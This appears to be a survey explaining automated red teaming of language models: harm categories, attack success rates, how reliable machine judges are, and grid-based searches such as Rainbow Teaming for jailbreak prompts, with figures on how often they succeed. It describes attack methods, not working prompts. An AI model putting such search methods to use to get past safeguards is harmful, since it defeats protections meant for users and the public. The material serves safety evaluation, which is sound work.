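# Automated red teaming guided by human-defined harm categories, and the limits of machine judgement on specialist content

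## Red teaming, harm categories and the judging of answers

Red teaming means probing an AI model for harmful or unwanted behaviour so that its developers can measure and fix it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it a little more broadly, as organised testing for weaknesses of any kind in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of people who build AI. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, this mostly means writing requests that might draw out something harmful, sending them, and reading the answers.

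Red teaming runs in a loop. A person or program writes a prompt, the target model (the model under test) answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as harmful. Prompts whose answers are judged harmful become the starting point for the next round. The loop is an automated search when a program writes and selects the prompts. A machine judge is a model or trained classifier that decides whether answers are harmful.

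Testers also need to know what they are looking for. A harm category is a kind of harm that people have named and described, such as fraud or chemical weapons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, keep harm categories separate from attack categories. A harm category describes the bad outcome, while an attack category describes the technique for getting a model to produce it, and testers can pair any technique with any harm. (A "jailbreak" is a prompt that someone has built to get past a model's safeguards.)

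### From crowdworkers to automated search

In manual red teaming, people write the attacks and judge the answers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to get it to say harmful things. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 people. The researchers left it to the workers to decide what counted as harmful.

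To measure how far people agreed, three reviewers each reread a sample of 1,000 conversations and rated them on the same scale. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49. People disagreed a good deal about what counted as a successful attack, even though most of the common material (insults, discrimination, bullying) needed no special training to understand.

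A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had given the same jobs to machines. One language model wrote questions, and the target, a large DeepMind chatbot, answered them. A smaller model, which the team had trained to recognise offensive replies, marked each answer. Given a one-line instruction and no examples, the first model wrote 500,000 questions, and the smaller model flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

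The team also trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, in this case based on the classifier's score. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions used the word "invisible". Training had settled on one approach that worked, as an automated search tends to do when nothing requires variety.

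The same experiment shows that the judge matters because the search moves towards whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. Perez and colleagues wrote that if a classifier raises many false alarms, testers should use it only to surface candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They thought missed failures were worse, since nobody rechecks an answer that the classifier has passed as harmless.

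Automated red teaming has spread mainly because there is so much to test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the growing number of products and risks made fully manual testing impractical for Microsoft's red team.

### Attack success rate

Most studies boil the outcome down to one number, the attack success rate: the share of test cases that the chosen judge counts as successful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give a clean definition. HarmBench is a public collection of 510 harmful behaviours, which its makers designed by hand and sorted into seven categories, one of them covering chemical and biological weapons and drugs. For a behaviour $y$, a red-teaming method $g$ and a target model $f$,

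$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the test prompts that the method $g$ generates for the behaviour, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's answer to prompt $i$, up to $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The classifier $c$ takes the answer and the behaviour and returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If a method generates 20 prompts and the classifier returns 1 for nine of the answers, the attack success rate is 9/20, or 45%.

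Nothing about the answers enters this formula except what $c$ returns. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the point by separating two things that share a name in most papers. One is the real criterion for success, which they suggest thinking of as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks the stated policy. The other is the judge, which is only a stand-in for that ruling, and often a poor one. An experiment delivers the judge's verdicts, while the conclusions people want to draw are about the criterion. Comparing two success rates therefore makes sense only if both estimate comparable quantities and both judges measure them validly. (Precision alone is no help. "The answer contains the word 'hibiscus'" is a perfectly precise criterion, as they point out, and has nothing to do with safety.)

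How much can the choice of judge change? Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Sixty-six of them reported an attack success rate, five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave no definition at all. The team then ran eight judges from this literature over identical answers. On 520 answers from one model, Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7%, against 5.0% from a human annotator. On an older model, Llama-2, the same two judges gave 4.4% and 3.5%. A paper using the HarmBench classifier could thus have called Llama-3 the safer model, and a paper using the moderation tool could have called it the more dangerous one. (The human labels showed almost no difference between the two.)

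Some of the disagreement between judges was error. The moderation tool flagged 32 Llama-3 answers that look like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Some of the disagreement also arose because the judges were assessing different things.

### Three questions about one answer

Maple and colleagues had the same problem when they could not reproduce the success rates reported for some published attacks. Depending on the study, success could mean that the model did not refuse, that it made a substantive attempt, or that its answer fulfilled the harmful objective. It helps to ask separately whether the model complied, whether its answer is specific, and whether the answer is correct enough to help someone.

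In a harmless example, someone asks a chatbot how to replace the drain pump in a particular washing machine and gets twelve confident numbered steps, with a part number and a screw size. The model has clearly complied, and the answer is specific. But the part number belongs to a different machine, and the steps have the owner disconnect the pump before draining the water. A repair technician would spot both mistakes at once. Someone who has never opened a washing machine would have to look up the part number to know it was wrong. They might work out the problem with the water, but may well discover it only when the water spills onto the floor.

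Early studies of jailbreaks asked only about compliance. They searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted anything without one as a success. That is cheap and fully reproducible, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes, but it is weak evidence that the model gave any real help. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one published attack with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and got outputs that were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their own judge is a language model working from a rubric, a written list of criteria and scores, and it adds the question of specificity:

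$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that rambles without saying anything, which is a real improvement. But a convincing answer can still be wrong, and the washing-machine answer would probably score close to 1 unless the judge knew the machine. Souly and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so an ordinary reader could check the replies, but the problem grows as the questions get harder.

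In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether machine judges notice when a harmless procedure no longer works. They took 137 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow and rearranged the steps so that at least one came before something it depended on. The StrongREJECT judge had accepted 136 of the original procedures, and it changed its verdict on two of those (1.5%) after the rearrangement. A simpler language-model judge with access to web search had accepted only 60 of the originals, but it changed its verdict on 81.7% of them. It also changed its verdict on 13.3% of the 60 when the steps were put in a different order that still worked. Both judges ran on the same underlying model. So a machine judge can notice that a procedure has stopped making sense, at least for everyday tasks, but whether it does depends heavily on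 its instructions and tools.

The same team collected 154 answers to harmful requests in which the answering model had opted for deliberately wrong content in place of a refusal. Five existing judging methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful attacks. (The team did not go back and verify that each answer was wrong, so the true error rates could be somewhat lower.)

If a specialist reads the nine successes from the earlier 20 test cases and finds that four of the answers would not work, the success rate falls from 45% to 25%, with the same target and the same prompts. By the specialist's count there are 15 failures, and the classifier counted four of them as successes. Its false positive rate, the share of failed or useless answers that a judge wrongly counts as successes, is therefore 4/15, or about 27%. But if the study measures how often the target complied, and the target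 complied in all nine cases, those four are not mistakes and 45% is the correct rate.

### Specialist content and who should judge it

A layperson can usually judge an answer's compliance and specificity by reading it, but specialist content is material whose correctness only someone trained in the field can normally assess. Ganguli and colleagues noticed this problem in their own data, where some crowdworkers had asked the assistant about making bombs or illegal drugs. It was not clear how anybody could rate the harmfulness of the replies without knowing about weapons or chemistry, and the researchers did not know whether their workers had that knowledge.

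Whether content is specialist depends partly on the reader. While labelling, Wan and colleagues found that an annotator with programming experience could tell whether code would work but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

The washing machine is a mild case because its owner can check the answer against the manufacturer's manual or try the repair. Specialist content tends to rule out both checks. The reference works are too technical for an outsider to compare with the answer, and they omit some of the knowledge that determines success. This missing knowledge is commonly called *tacit knowledge*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as practical expertise that people usually build only through hands-on laboratory work. The same report finds that general-purpose AI systems can already supply some of it.

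The standard examples come from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and chemical weapons show the problem most clearly. Unlike an insult, which is harmful as text, instructions for a chemical weapon do most of their harm only if they work, and a judge cannot safely or lawfully test them. A wrong answer still shows that the target's safeguards failed, which its developer will want to know, but it gives an attacker little or no help.

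Developers' own danger thresholds turn on that difference. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the CBRN line if its expert-level instruction, going materially beyond what public tools and research offer, would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. A model that is willing but wrong does not meet that description. (The most direct test of it is an uplift study, an experiment that compares what people achieve with a model and without it.)

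Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of judging free-text answers because they can be marked against an answer key. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which treats chemical weapons as a separate risk, uses such a test to measure knowledge of hazardous chemistry. The models in its comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where random guessing would give 25%. The report acknowledges that these scores measure knowledge and do not by themselves demonstrate any capability to make a weapon. The scores also do not show whether a model would refuse a real request. Red teaming has to examine what a model writes in response to a request, so a person or a machine must still judge the answer.

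There are three main views on who should judge the answers. The first is that machines can do it, and HarmBench makes their task easier by counting a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour as a success even if the content is wrong. The second, held by Bullwinkel and colleagues, is that in highly specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN, only people with advanced training or long practical experience in the field can evaluate the content accurately. The third is that experts should write a rubric describing what a correct and dangerous answer would contain, and a machine should apply it to every answer the search produces.

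## Steering automated search with human-defined categories, and the case against fixed categories

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into automated search to keep it from settling on a single trick, which happened to Perez and colleagues' question-writer. Before the search starts, people list the kinds of harm and the kinds of attack they want to test, and the search then has to find a good prompt for every combination. The method is a form of quality-diversity search, which comes from evolutionary computing. It looks for a collection of solutions that differ in ways people have specified, each as good as possible of its kind, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for the single best solution.

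### How the search fills its archive

The archive is a grid. In the main safety experiments, it has 10 harm categories along one side and 10 attack styles along the other, and each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt so far for its combination. The harm categories include criminal planning, self-harm, and violence and hate. An attack style is a general way of presenting a request, such as role play.

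A cell's pair of labels is its descriptor. Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of all possible prompts, $d(x)$ for the descriptor of a prompt $x$, and $f(x)$ for how well the prompt works. For every descriptor $z$ in the grid, the aim is to find

$$x_z^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{X},\; d(x)=z} f(x)$$

or in words, the most effective prompt among those that carry the labels $z$. So there are 100 small competitions in place of one large one. A brilliant prompt about fraud cannot win a cell in the self-harm row, however weak the prompts there are.

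A language model writes the starting prompts from the category names. After that, each round of the search goes like this:

1. The program picks a prompt at random from the archive, as the parent, and picks a different cell for the new prompt to go into. The choice leans towards cells whose current prompts do badly.
2. A language model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the new cell's harm category and once to fit its attack style.
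3. The program throws the new prompt away if its wording is too close to the parent's. This happened to about 24% of them.
4. The target model answers the new prompt, and a machine judge compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

Choosing the cell in advance removes the need for a classifier to sort the prompts afterwards. It also prevents whole categories from being left out when the model rewrites prompts, and reduces the effort spent on cells that already hold an effective prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparing prompts over scoring them because a fixed scale has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better one cannot score higher. They also worried that the search would favour prompts that a numerical scorer had overrated.

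The judge in step 4 compares only the two answers, not the prompts, and picks the more unsafe one. The step does not check whether that answer still belongs to the cell's labelled harm category.

### What a 92% success rate means here

The search ran for 2,000 rounds over 100 cells, which averages 20 candidates per cell if each round produces one candidate. The average could be higher because the program can also handle prompts in batches. Cells where attacks keep failing get more attempts than cells where an attack succeeds early.

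After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archive's prompts successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all small open models from 2023 and 2024. Each of the archive's 100 cells holds a prompt, so at 92%, about 92 cells hold one that works and the other eight or so hold the best failed attempt. The success rate across all of the roughly 2,000 attempts could have been much lower, because the archive keeps only the best prompt for each cell.

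GPT-4 counted any unsafe answer as a success, so an unsafe answer about burglary would count in the self-harm row. Llama Guard, a safety classifier built around a list of harm categories, applied a stricter test by checking whether each answer violated the category of its own cell. It measured a 95% success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B. This is some evidence that the labels are meaningful, but the check is not fully independent because Llama Guard's scores had also steered the choice of cells during the search.

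The team tried the same method on cybersecurity, with a grid of 10 tactics from a standard catalogue of cyberattacks and 10 bands of prompt length. An automatic evaluation counted all 100 cells as successful against each of four target models. Human experts reviewed one archive per model and put the success rates at 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%. Judging cybersecurity content takes some training, and Samvelyan and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the field needed a better automatic evaluation.

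### Carrying prompts from one category to another

Part of the argument for a grid is that a prompt that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another. Two simplified versions of the search test this. "Same Cell Mutations" had each rewritten prompt compete only for its parent's cell, so each cell developed alone. "No Stepping Stones" ignored the archive's prompts and wrote every candidate from scratch. The full method outperformed both against Llama 2-chat 7B. Since "Same Cell Mutations" also reused earlier prompts, the result suggests that moving prompts between categories adds to the benefit of reusing them.

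The clearest numbers come from a harmless version of the experiment, in which the search looked for trivia questions that a model would get wrong. The archive sorted questions into cells by topic, question word and length. The search filled 97% of the cells when it built on earlier questions and 90% when it wrote each question from scratch. The questions written from scratch were also less effective and more alike.

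Because prompts move so easily between cells, the number of successful cells is not a count of separate weaknesses. The harm categories overlap, as Samvelyan and colleagues point out, so slight variations of one trick can fill many cells. To measure this, they switched off the filter in step 3. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts also became more alike, with Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rising from 0.42 to 0.79.

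The team also used the prompts for training. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the resulting archives, and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate on those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the trained model, with the same 100 cells, the rate reached 39%. The model had become far harder to attack, and using the same grid made the results comparable. But anyone who tested only the 300 old prompts would have concluded that the model was almost entirely safe in these categories, even though a new search could still succeed in about 39 of the 100 cells.

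### Where the categories come from

To create HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues began with the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI and had GPT-4 combine them into one summary. They then wrote behaviours by hand that they thought would break laws or widely held norms. The seven resulting categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm. Nerve agents, pathogens and recreational drugs share a category, while copyright has its own. The categories roughly follow what regulators were discussing and what companies were being sued over at the time.

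Safety classifiers are another source of categories. The harm categories in Rainbow Teaming extend the list that Llama Guard uses. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses all 14 categories from a later version, Llama Guard 3, unchanged. This is convenient because the classifier can then both score the answers and assign them to categories, but it is also somewhat circular. When the list of harms and the judge of harms come from the same source, the search can find new prompts but will struggle to find a harm that the list leaves out.

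Regulation is a third source of categories, and it produces much longer lists. Responding to evidence that existing benchmarks miss some of the categories named in AI regulation, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the AIR taxonomy in *AutoRedTeamer*. It has 43 harm categories at its third level and 314 at its fourth and lowest.

### From seven categories to 314

AutoRedTeamer starts from nothing more than a category's name. A language model breaks the name down into components and imagines situations in which each might come up. Another component writes test prompts for those situations, and another picks attacks from a library, guided by a record of which attacks have worked before. One machine judge scores the answers, and a separate check replaces any prompt that has drifted away from its category. (Rainbow Teaming's judge does no such check during the search.)

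The baseline for AutoRedTeamer was AIR-Bench, a fixed set of human-curated test prompts covering the same categories. Against Llama 3-Instruct 8B, the AIR-Bench prompts had a success rate of 21%, compared with 90% for AutoRedTeamer's. Some of that gap comes from AutoRedTeamer's ability to rewrite prompts that failed, so the result is not evidence that finer categories alone lead to more successful attacks.

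The 314 categories are only partly human-defined, because people supplied the names and a language model worked out what each one covers. This is probably fine for "hate speech". But if the model knows a specialist field only superficially, its breakdown of that category will be superficial too, and the results will still appear under the right heading.

Finer categories also require more search rounds. With 314 categories and 10 attack styles, a Rainbow Teaming archive would have 3,140 cells, and 2,000 rounds would produce an average of about 0.6 candidates per cell. Keeping the average at 20 would take 62,800 rounds.

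And a method that does well on broad categories may do badly on narrow ones. Zhou and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming themselves on 240 specific behaviours from HarmBench:

| Target model | Rainbow Teaming (rerun by Zhou and colleagues) | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 69% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 71% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 28% |

These figures come from a competitor's rerun with different targets and a different judge, so they aren't directly comparable with the original 92%. Another automated method, AutoDAN-Turbo, did better than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o, reaching 76%. The change of task probably matters too, because any kind of fraud can fill a fraud cell, whereas an attack on a HarmBench behaviour succeeds only if the target attempts that particular behaviour.

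Samvelyan and colleagues found something similar when they tested their method on JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 harmful behaviours. They generated ten prompts for each behaviour and gave the target four chances to produce a harmful answer to each prompt. Llama Guard detected at least one success for 41 of the 100 behaviours, while the benchmark's own classifier detected at least one for seven. Both figures were better than the rival method's in the same test, but far below 92%. The team acknowledges that its approach is less likely to produce a prompt for a specific behaviour, and argues that this would make it less useful to someone with bad intentions.

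### Requests with both good and bad uses

A harm category's definition needs to cover what it excludes as well as what it includes. A request for an encryption function could come from someone writing security software or ransomware. Mazeika and colleagues call such requests "dual-intent" and found them throughout earlier test sets. Including them makes a benchmark hard to interpret, because a developer has good reasons to let a model answer. The team therefore made several passes through HarmBench, removing or altering behaviours until it was very unlikely that most people would want a model to perform them for benign reasons.

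Excluding ambiguous requests makes the success rate much easier to interpret, because if a model ought to refuse every item, every non-refusal is a failure of some kind. But the benchmark then provides little information about the excluded requests, which are a large share of what people ask in a field like chemistry, where a lot of knowledge has medical, industrial and academic uses. Two models that refuse every plainly hostile request in the chemical weapons category would get the same score, even if one was quite careless with ambiguous requests and the other was so cautious with them that chemists found it useless.

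HarmBench also tests whether an answer would give a malicious user anything that a search engine would not. One of its researchers took 20 random behaviours from each of three sets and spent 10 minutes on Google trying to accomplish each behaviour. The search was enough for 55% and 50% of the behaviours from two older test sets, but for none of HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, which come with a specific document or situation attached. The experiment was small and had only one searcher, but it shows that successful answers to two prompts in the same category can differ greatly in how much they would help a malicious user.

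### The argument for exploring first

Rainbow Teaming lists its predefined categories as a limitation and suggests that future versions might discover categories automatically. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, had already made a stronger objection. They argue that most automated red teaming assumes the hard part, learning to recognise the harm, is already done. If a team already has a classifier that recognises the harm, it could use it to filter the model's training data or its answers, and the search adds little. They think the effort should go into finding failures nobody has described yet, which they compare to looking for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles.

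Their procedure therefore starts with the model's behaviour. The team samples a wide range of outputs from the target model and has people read and label them. These labels define what counts as a failure, and the team trains a classifier on them. An automated search then looks for prompts that produce more such failures.

They tried this on GPT-3, with false statements as the harm. People labelled 20,000 of the model's statements. The plan was to sort them into true and false, but reading them made it obvious that many were neither. Some were opinions, some were vague, and some were too obscure for an ordinary person to know. So the team added a third label, "neither", which 18% of the statements received.

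For comparison, the team ran the same search with a classifier trained on an existing dataset labelled only "true" and "false". The search learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably marked as false. With the three-label classifier, the search produced prompts about US politics, and the answers touched on common subjects of misinformation. The categories drawn from reading the model's own output were harder for the search to exploit than those taken from the existing dataset.

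The objection about filters applies most strongly to harm categories that a classifier can detect reliably and inexpensively. It is weaker for specialist content, where a classifier may easily recognise the topic but be unable to distinguish a dangerous answer from a textbook one. A filter on the topic would block both, so red teaming is still useful there even when the category is well known.

Exploring first has its own difficulty with specialist content. The labellers judged whether a typical person would know a statement to be true or false, and they marked uncommon knowledge as "neither". That rule is sensible for catching obvious falsehoods, but in advanced chemistry it would put nearly everything of interest under "neither". Even on this everyday material, the two labellers of each statement agreed only 60.5% of the time.

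Casper and colleagues, like Rainbow Teaming, use categories that are fixed by the time the search starts. The two approaches differ on when people should define the harm and whether they should look at the model first.

### Dropping the seed prompts and varying the user

Other critics object to the search's starting material rather than its definition of harm. Many methods rewrite existing harmful requests, called "seed" prompts. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, argue that the results stay close in meaning to the seeds and so miss a good deal. Instead of using seeds, their system gives a language model a description of an imaginary person, drawn from a large public collection, and has it write prompts from that person's point of view. A second model predicts how many of six small target models each prompt would succeed against, and the system sends weak prompts back for revision.

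AutoRed-Hard, the set of 820 prompts with the top score, succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rates of four human-written test sets were at most about 3% against GPT-4o and 1% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AutoRed prompts were also more varied than those from five seed-based methods, measured by the distance between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

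When Diao and colleagues had models classify the prompts in AutoRed-Hard without answering them, GPT-4o labelled 70% as harmful and Llama 3 70B only 16%. They take this to mean that the harm is well hidden. It could also mean that some of the prompts are ambiguous, like those HarmBench excluded, in which case part of the high success rate reflects legitimate questions and a strict judge. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

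A search without named categories still concentrates on some areas more than others. Healthcare, construction and manufacturing account for almost 55% of the personas behind the successful prompts in AutoRed-Hard, although nobody chose to focus on those industries. Harm categories also entered at the judging stage, because Llama Guard 2, the classifier that determined what counted as harmful, was trained on a list of harms.

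*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fixed grid of harms and attack styles but adds a simulated user, either an expert in red teaming or an ordinary person such as a yoga instructor. Human red teamers with different backgrounds try different things and notice different problems, and the grid alone doesn't specify who is making the request.

The baseline method, RainbowPlus, is a successor to Rainbow Teaming and had an 11% success rate against GPT-4o in this test. Two handwritten expert personas raised the rate to 18% and 28%, but the prompts became more alike, and their diversity score fell from 0.61 to about 0.5. Two handwritten personas of ordinary users reached only 13% each. When a model wrote personas to suit each prompt, experts reached 23% with about the original diversity, while ordinary users reached 15% with the highest diversity score, 0.67.

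The simulated user makes a difference, though there is some tension between how often the prompts work and how varied they are. It is harder to say whether it exposes new *kinds* of harm, which was the reason for trying it. The diversity score counts shared words, and the reported embedding distances measure how far prompts moved in meaning. Neither would show that a simulated user, such as a yoga instructor, had run into a problem that no category covers. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so any blind spot it has would affect all three steps.

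### Whether coverage can be measured without categories

Supporters of categories have a good reply to this, that an open search gives no way to tell what it has missed. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) make this argument most carefully in *AUTOPI*. They study prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Their categories are techniques rather than harms, but the argument applies to harm categories too.

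An attack success rate doesn't measure how many different ways a target can fail. In results cited from a system called ASPIRE, a search that only refined what already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that only explored had a lower success rate, 40.0%, but found 81.

The consequence for safety claims is simple to write down. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the full set of categories, and let $R_c(f)$ be the share of cases in which the target $f$ holds out against a determined attacker who is limited to category $c$. If an evaluation tests only some of the categories, $S\subset\mathcal{C}$, then

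$$\min_{c\in S}R_c(f)\;\ge\;\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}R_c(f)$$

Skipping categories in an evaluation can only make a target's worst case look better than it is. Suppose a target resists attacks 95% of the time in nine categories and 40% of the time in a tenth. An evaluation that skips the tenth will report 95% as the worst case, and without a list of categories, nobody would know that one had been skipped.

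Could a general measure of variety do the same job? Damianakis and Psounis think not, because small edits to the surface of a text can increase its distance from other texts without making it a different attack. They define coverage as the share of categories with at least one success, and they apply one labelling procedure to the output of every method they compare. By that measure their own search, which goes through a published list item by item, covered more than 90% of the techniques on the list against one target, and no competing method got past 65%. (It is not surprising that a search built around a list does well at covering the list. The competitors were not trying to.)

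Wang and colleagues used a grid of 14 harm categories and 11 attack styles, and measured coverage as the share of the 154 cells that contain a prompt. Their method trains several models to write prompts, each assigned some of the attack styles, and it covered between 96% and 98% of the grid on three targets. When they ran Rainbow Teaming on the same targets, it covered 40%, 66% and 46%.

Those last figures seem to conflict with Rainbow Teaming's report that every cell in its archive was full. The difference is probably due largely to who does the labelling. Rainbow Teaming files a prompt under the cell it was written for. Wang and colleagues use a classifier to categorise the finished prompt, so a prompt written for one harm that ends up closer to another leaves its intended cell empty. The grid, targets and starting prompts also differed, and the figures again come from a competitor's rerun.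 Even so, a claim to have covered every category is much weaker when the same system wrote the prompts and assigned the labels.

Some of the cells that count as covered for Llama 3.1 8B hold prompts that work poorly. The study also reports the sum of the harmfulness scores over all the cells, where each score runs from 0 to 1. For this model the sum was 102.2 with 96% of 154 cells occupied, an average of about 0.69 per occupied cell.

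Wang and colleagues acknowledge that dividing up the attack styles differently could also change the size of the cells and the scores, but they leave measuring the effect to later work. Changing only the model that labels the attack styles lowered the Llama score from 102.2 to 96.2, although their method stayed ahead of the two rival methods in that check.

Both sides have a point. As the critics said, coverage is measured against a list somebody wrote, so a search can reach 100% and still miss a harm that nobody listed. But the critics have no way to show that an open search hasn't neglected a harm everybody already knows about. For a harm as well known as chemical weapons, the second problem seems more serious, because we don't need a search to discover the category, but it is hard to know how thoroughly anyone has tested it.

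### What a filled "chemical weapons" cell would show

Suppose an archive has a row for chemical weapons, and after 2,000 rounds a machine judge marks one cell in that row as a success. The cell shows that at least one prompt got the target model to produce a response the judge classified as unsafe under that heading, and it shows little else.

A category that includes chemical weapons may also cover much else. HarmBench's category also includes biological weapons and drugs. Wang and colleagues use a single category, "Indiscriminate Weapons", for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons. This category accounts for 11 of the 154 cells, one for each attack style, and an answer about any of the five kinds of weapon can fill any of those cells. A search could therefore reach full coverage without finding a single successful prompt about chemistry.

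A narrower category would still cover a whole field. Experts divide a chemical weapons threat into stages that require different knowledge, and a target might refuse questions about every stage but one. If the field had 40 distinct topics, the search would fill the same cell whether the target complied on one topic or all 40.

Rainbow Teaming is also designed to steer its search towards cells where the current prompt does badly, so the first convincing success in a cell makes further attempts there less likely. This is sensible if the aim is to fill the grid, but someone who wanted to know how deep a weakness goes would do the opposite and concentrate on cells where a prompt had already succeeded.

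Keeping more prompts in each cell leaves the categories as broad as before and may not make the prompts much more varied. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) changed the archive so that a cell keeps every prompt above a certain score. Against one target, *RainbowPlus* collected 10,418 prompts, or about a hundred per cell on average, compared with 100 in total for Rainbow Teaming. However, they measured variety only for a version with one prompt per cell, because the calculation is too slow for the full collection. It is therefore unclear whether a hundred prompts in a cell are a hundred different questions or a few questions repeated many times.

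An unsuccessful cell is also hard to interpret, because the target may still be vulnerable there. If each attempt had a 1 in 20 chance of success, 20 independent attempts would all fail with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. This is only a rough guide, because attempts in a real search build on earlier ones and the harder cells get extra tries. The trained Llama 2 model shows the same problem, since it refused nearly all the old prompts but new ones succeeded in 39% of the cells.

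Dividing the category into finer pieces would make the grid more informative about chemistry, but it would also require more searching, as the 314 categories illustrate. Someone who knows the field would have to define the pieces, since a language model working from a category's name would only reproduce its own understanding of the subject. A judge would still determine whether each new cell was filled, and the judge in Rainbow Teaming keeps whichever answer looks more unsafe, whether or not the chemistry is right.

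## The case for machine judges

The first argument for machine judges is the number of verdicts required, since an automated search needs one for every candidate prompt. Each round of Rainbow Teaming makes two calls to the model that rewrites prompts, one to the target and four to the judge. The judge compares each pair of answers twice in each order, in case it favours whichever answer comes first. In 2,000 rounds, the judge is called 8,000 times, each time for a batch of prompts, usually 16. Samvelyan and colleagues typically finished a run in about two days.

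A human judge would have to compare up to 32,000 pairs of answers for a single archive. At a minute per pair, that would take about 530 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work, and the search would have to pause after every round until the verdicts were in.

Machine judges are also far cheaper than human ones. Souly and colleagues spent their $2,500 labelling budget on human ratings for 1,361 answers, or about $1.84 per answer. With their machine judge, they could test a dozen attack methods on all 313 of their questions, generating and scoring 3,756 answers in about 15 minutes for less than $1. The machine was several thousand times cheaper per answer, and specialists would probably have charged more than these labellers did.

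Machine judges can also be repeatable. Anyone can download the HarmBench classifier and run the same judge on new answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained their own classifier partly because a company can change a closed model without warning or withdraw it within a year, which makes old results impossible to reproduce. Many machine judges lack this advantage because they run on closed models or on settings that let the verdict vary between runs. Even a repeatable judge can make the same mistake every time, so the case for machine judges also depends on how well their verdicts match human ones.

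### Agreement with people

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Llama Guard could stand in for human judges, using 100 prompts and answers from the team's archives. Two people agreed on whether an answer was unsafe 83% of the time. A person and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time, and a person and Llama Guard 78%. The team concluded that both models were reasonable substitutes for human evaluation. People marked 70% of the answers as unsafe, GPT-4 66% and Llama Guard 77%.

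Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two people who each mark 70% of answers as unsafe at random will still agree 58% of the time. A rough correction for this, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, gives about 0.60 for two people, 0.56 for a person and GPT-4, and 0.44 for a person and Llama Guard. So GPT-4 still looks almost as good as a second person, but Llama Guard looks noticeably worse.

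Four of the paper's authors labelled the answers by hand in one session, without knowing the mix of answers or the success rates from the machine judges. They followed Llama Guard's own list of harms, so the check measures how well people and machines apply the same list. The authors report no specialist training, and the task did not require any, because a labeller only had to mark whether the target had refused or answered safely, or had broken the rules.

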